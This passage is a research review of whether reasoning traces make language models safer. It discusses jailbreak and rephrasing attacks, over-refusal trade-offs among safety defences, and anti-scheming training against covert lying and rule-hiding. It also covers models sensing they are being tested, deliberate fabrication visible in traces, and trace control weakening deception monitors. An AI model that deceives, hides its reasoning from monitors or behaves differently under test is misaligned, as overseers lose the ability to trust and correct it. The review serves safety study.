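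The bottom row probably exaggerates the benefit of thinking, because level 1 was tested only on prompts that had succeeded against a model that thought for longer, and level 5 only on prompts that had succeeded against one that thought less. The number of attempts doesn't have this bias. It doubled between the lowest and highest levels but barely changed between levels 2 and 4.

Thinking for longer did not clearly help when an automated attacker had up to 25 attempts to rephrase a harmful request. The attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model thought. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the requests. Many sought information that also has legitimate uses, so answering might not break OpenAI's rules once the wording no longer revealed a harmful purpose. That is a reasonable defence of the model's reasoning, but the answer could still help someone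 with a harmful purpose.

In some mathematics tests, a little thinking made the attack more likely to succeed, but further thinking made it less likely. This happened when the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, probably because the model had to reason a little to calculate that number.

Zaremba and colleagues say a model can respond safely under attack only if it can distinguish instructions from other text, suitable safety rules exist, it knows those rules, and it can apply them to unfamiliar cases. They say their results concern only the last condition. This fits the evidence that thinking improves judgment mainly when the model has something definite to check.

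*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer thinking could also protect smaller open models, including Qwen3. But if the attacker could read the trace, longer thinking consistently made the models less robust. Longer traces have more places for something harmful to appear. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each 100 tokens of a trace had an independent 2% chance of containing something dangerous, a 500-token trace would have about a 10% chance and a 5,000-token trace about a 64% chance.

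### What happens when researchers remove the reasoning

*SIGMA* (2026) comes close to the two-by-two test that can separate the effects of training and thinking. The study trained a model to reason over a *model spec*, a document that describes how a model should behave, then tested the original and trained models with thinking on and off. Turning thinking off made the trained model worse on two or three of the four benchmarks. It had a larger effect on the trained model than on the original, so the training seems to have made thinking more useful for safety.

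The trained model still did better than the original when both had thinking off, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on a reasoning trace. It's unclear how much of the benefit does depend on one. The model learned its new behaviour by writing traces, so it may do worse without them partly because it had less practice answering directly.

Reasoning about written rules can also help a model that has had no extra training. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) tested a three-step procedure in which a model considers rules about safety and behaviour before answering. Removing any one step lowered the model's scores, and removing all three lowered them most. In a small test on health and biochemistry, the procedure didn't make Qwen3-14B's answers less accurate.

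Smaller models may learn to reason about safety rules but keep some of their earlier unsafe behavior. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) used seven reasoning models to teach six ordinary models to reason about safety rules. Of the harmful requests that a trained model first answered unsafely, many got safe answers in more than half of eight samples. The trained model's internal state also tended to be closer to the original model's after an unsafe answer than after a safe one.

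They used this pattern as a defence, choosing whichever of the eight answers was least like the original model's. This cut attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three test sets, but it also lowered scores by 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test. The method might simply favour refusals, since a refusal is likely to be quite unlike the answer of a model that usually complies. The main safety results don't show whether it does, because they cover only harmful requests.

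Researchers have also used deliberative alignment to reduce covert actions, such as lying or hiding rule violations. According to a summary by DAIR.AI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* found large but incomplete reductions in o3 and o4-mini. Some of the improvement probably came from the models detecting that they were being tested, and later training for ability reversed some of the benefit.

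### Do the paired comparisons support the method?

The paired comparisons are consistent with deliberative alignment working, but they don't show that it does. Li and colleagues found that thinking made GPT-OSS safer, and GPT-OSS comes from the company that developed deliberative alignment. Thinking made Qwen3 less safe under ordinary jailbreaks, and its reasoning training concentrated on mathematics and code.

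This is only a correlation across a few model families. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 differ in their base models and safety data as well as their reasoning training. The GPT-OSS result also depends on an improvised non-thinking mode. GLM-4.5-Air, from a different company, also became safer with thinking.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-OSS was already harder to attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning protects models more when they are already fairly robust. It also argues that training a model on examples of attacks should make its later reasoning more useful. If so, a developer might get some of the same benefit without teaching the model to recall a written policy.

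A direct test would be to train two copies of one base model on the same requests and final answers. The first copy's training traces would include reasoning about the safety rules, while the second's would be about as long but not mention them. Researchers would then test both copies with thinking on and off. If the benefit comes from reasoning about the rules, thinking should improve d′ more in the first copy.

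### Nine defences and their costs

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* tested nine defences on the same four models and prompts as its main experiments. Three add text to the trace while the model is thinking, and the other six train the model further. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, with d′ calculated from the two error rates.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | d′ |
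|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.43 |
| PSR | Adds regular self-checks to the trace | 86.9% | 6.1% | 0.42 |
| SafeRemind | Adds safety reminders at key points in the trace | 80.8% | 11.0% | 0.36 |
| SafePath | Starts the trace with a short safety statement | 68.2% | 13.5% | 0.63 |
| STAR-1 | Trains on 1,000 traces about safety policies | 41.0% | 45.5% | 0.34 |
| SafeKey | Trains the model to write a key sentence about safety | 56.3% | 28.0% | 0.42 |
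| R1-ACT | Trains on traces that include a harm check | 57.0% | 37.8% | 0.13 |
| ThinkSafe | Trains on the model's own safety reasoning | 30.9% | 44.6% | 0.63 |
| RAPO | Trains the model to match its safety analysis to the risk | 34.7% | 35.0% | 0.78 |
| STAIR | Combines safety reasoning with preference training | 53.8% | 45.3% | 0.02 |

Every defence that lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate also raised its over-refusal rate. ThinkSafe prevented more harmful answers than any other defence, but the model then refused nearly half of the harmless requests. If a service received 1,000 requests like those in the test, 100 of them harmful, ThinkSafe would prevent about 56 harmful answers and cause about 347 more refusals of harmless requests, or roughly six for each harmful answer prevented. It would cause far fewer of these refusals in ordinary use, because the researchers chose harmless prompts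 that tend to provoke them.

Judged by d′, some defences look a little better than the Princeton team suggested. The team concluded that the defences mostly just shift the balance between the two errors, but RAPO and, less clearly, ThinkSafe and SafePath seem to have improved Qwen3-8B's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The other six didn't, and STAIR left the model refusing both kinds almost equally often.

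But an improvement in one model often doesn't carry over to another. After RAPO training, Phi-4-Reasoning refused 53.4% of harmless requests but only 44.6% of harmful ones. STAR-1 training cut GPT-OSS-20B's over-refusal rate from 44.9% to 14.8%, but raised its attack success rate from 26.5% to 71.7%. Training on another model's safety reasoning may have weakened the safety training that OpenAI had already given the model.

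SafeRemind's results also varied. It uses *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token, to detect when the model is settling on a decision, then inserts a safety reminder. In Olmo 3 7B Think, it cut the attack success rate from 70.6% to 32.5% and raised the over-refusal rate from 21.2% to 44.9%. The model's d′ rose from 0.26 to 0.58, so the reminders seem to have made it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones as well as more cautious. But in Phi-4-Reasoning, over-refusal rose from 38.5% to 70.4%, and the model then refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones.

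The three defences that add text to the trace usually made models switch less often between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. The Princeton team interpret this as less deliberation. But most of the original switches had no measurable effect on the answer, so losing them isn't necessarily harmful.

### Why ThinkSafe's designers got better results

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) is designed to use knowledge that a model already has. The researchers tell the model that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, then record its reasoning and answer. A safety classifier filters out any response it flags as unsafe. The researchers then remove the added instruction and train the model on the remaining responses, mixed with its normal answers to harmless requests.

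In their own tests on Qwen3-8B, the average of three harmful-response rates and the over-refusal rate on XSTest fell from 19.57% to 4.50%. Because the four rates average 4.50%, the over-refusal rate was at most 18%, far below the 44.6% that the Princeton team measured.

Their results for Qwen3-1.7B show how ThinkSafe compares with other kinds of safety training.

| Safety training | Harmful responses, StrongREJECT | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
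|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 51.1% | 1.2% |
| DirectRefusal | 5.8% | 35.8% | 61.6% |
| STAR-1 | 7.7% | 46.6% | 10.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 9.6% | 29.2% | 2.0% |

DirectRefusal, which trains the model to refuse without reasoning first, caused far more over-refusal than either method that uses reasoning traces. This is some of the better evidence that deliberation is useful in safety training, but differences in the training data could explain part of the gap. For example, ThinkSafe's data include harmless requests, which should discourage unnecessary refusals.

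The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement about ThinkSafe. Lee and colleagues measured over-refusal only on XSTest, where the untrained 1.7B and 4B models refused about 1% of harmless requests. The Princeton team used 2,885 harmless requests from three collections, and the untrained Qwen3-8B refused 6% of them. A model could easily become too cautious about borderline requests and still do well on XSTest.

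The studies also used different harmful requests. Lee and colleagues included HarmBench and StrongREJECT, whereas the Princeton team used disguised WildJailbreak requests and expert-written ones about security threats. The scoring may matter as well. Lee and colleagues measured how often responses were harmful, while the Princeton team measured how often models failed to refuse. A reply that avoids the harmful part of a request without refusing could count as harmless under the first measure but as a failure under the second.

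### The case for keeping readable traces

A trace can be useful for safety even if it doesn't improve the answer, because people and monitoring software can read it. In the o1 system card, OpenAI contrasted traces with the numbers inside a network, from which researchers had been able to identify only fairly simple concepts.

OpenAI tested this idea by having GPT-4o look for deception in about 100,000 of o1-preview's traces and answers. It flagged 0.17% of them. In about a quarter of those, the model had made something up and the trace contained evidence that this was deliberate. For example, a user who finds that an academic reference doesn't exist can't tell from the answer alone whether it was a mistake or a deliberate invention, but the trace can help distinguish them.

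The true rate of deception could be higher than 0.17%. GPT-4o was 92% accurate on a small test set of deceptive and honest responses. If it had wrongly flagged 8% of honest responses in the larger test, it would have flagged thousands, but it flagged only 180. So most of its mistakes on the small set may have been deceptive responses it missed.

Monitoring is more reliable if a model can't easily control what its reasoning trace reveals. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reasoning models had little of this control. But GPT-6 Astra has more of it than an earlier model, so developers need to measure it again in each new model.

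Li and colleagues found that even a model that isn't hiding anything can produce an unsafe answer after an apparently safe trace. Deliberative alignment could also make traces harder to interpret, because a model trained on traces about safety rules may learn to mention the rules whether or not they affect its decision. Monitors should therefore check the model's answer and actions as well as its trace.

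Readable traces can also leak private data and dangerous details. A hosted service can monitor the full trace while hiding it from users, but the developer of an open-weight model can't hide the trace from people who run the model themselves.

### What developers and evaluators could do

Developers should test thinking and non-thinking modes on the same requests, with the same judge and system instructions. Developers may be able to turn thinking off internally even when customers can't. The tests should include attackers who adapt to the model's responses, since Zaremba and colleagues found that longer thinking helped against known jailbreaks but not clearly against repeated rephrasing. Developers should also repeat the comparison after major training changes, because these can reverse the result, as they did with Olmo 3 Think.

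Every result should include both the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate. Reporting both is especially important for safety training such as the 50-example repair of s1.1, which greatly reduced harmful answers but has no published over-refusal rate. The harmless requests used to measure over-refusal should resemble the harmful ones in style and subject, or a model could score well by refusing anything that looks unusual. A developer that claims better judgment should also report d′, or show that the attack success rate fell while the over-refusal rate stayed the same.

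Evaluators should count unsafe traces separately from unsafe answers. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B describes ways to evade drug detection in its trace, then refuses to help in its answer.

The most useful reporting format would give four rates: how often both the trace and the answer are unsafe, how often only the trace is, how often only the answer is, and how often neither is. The rate at which only the answer is unsafe would show how often a monitor that reads only traces could miss an unsafe answer. For closed models, evaluators would need access to the full traces to calculate these rates, because a summary could leave out the unsafe part.
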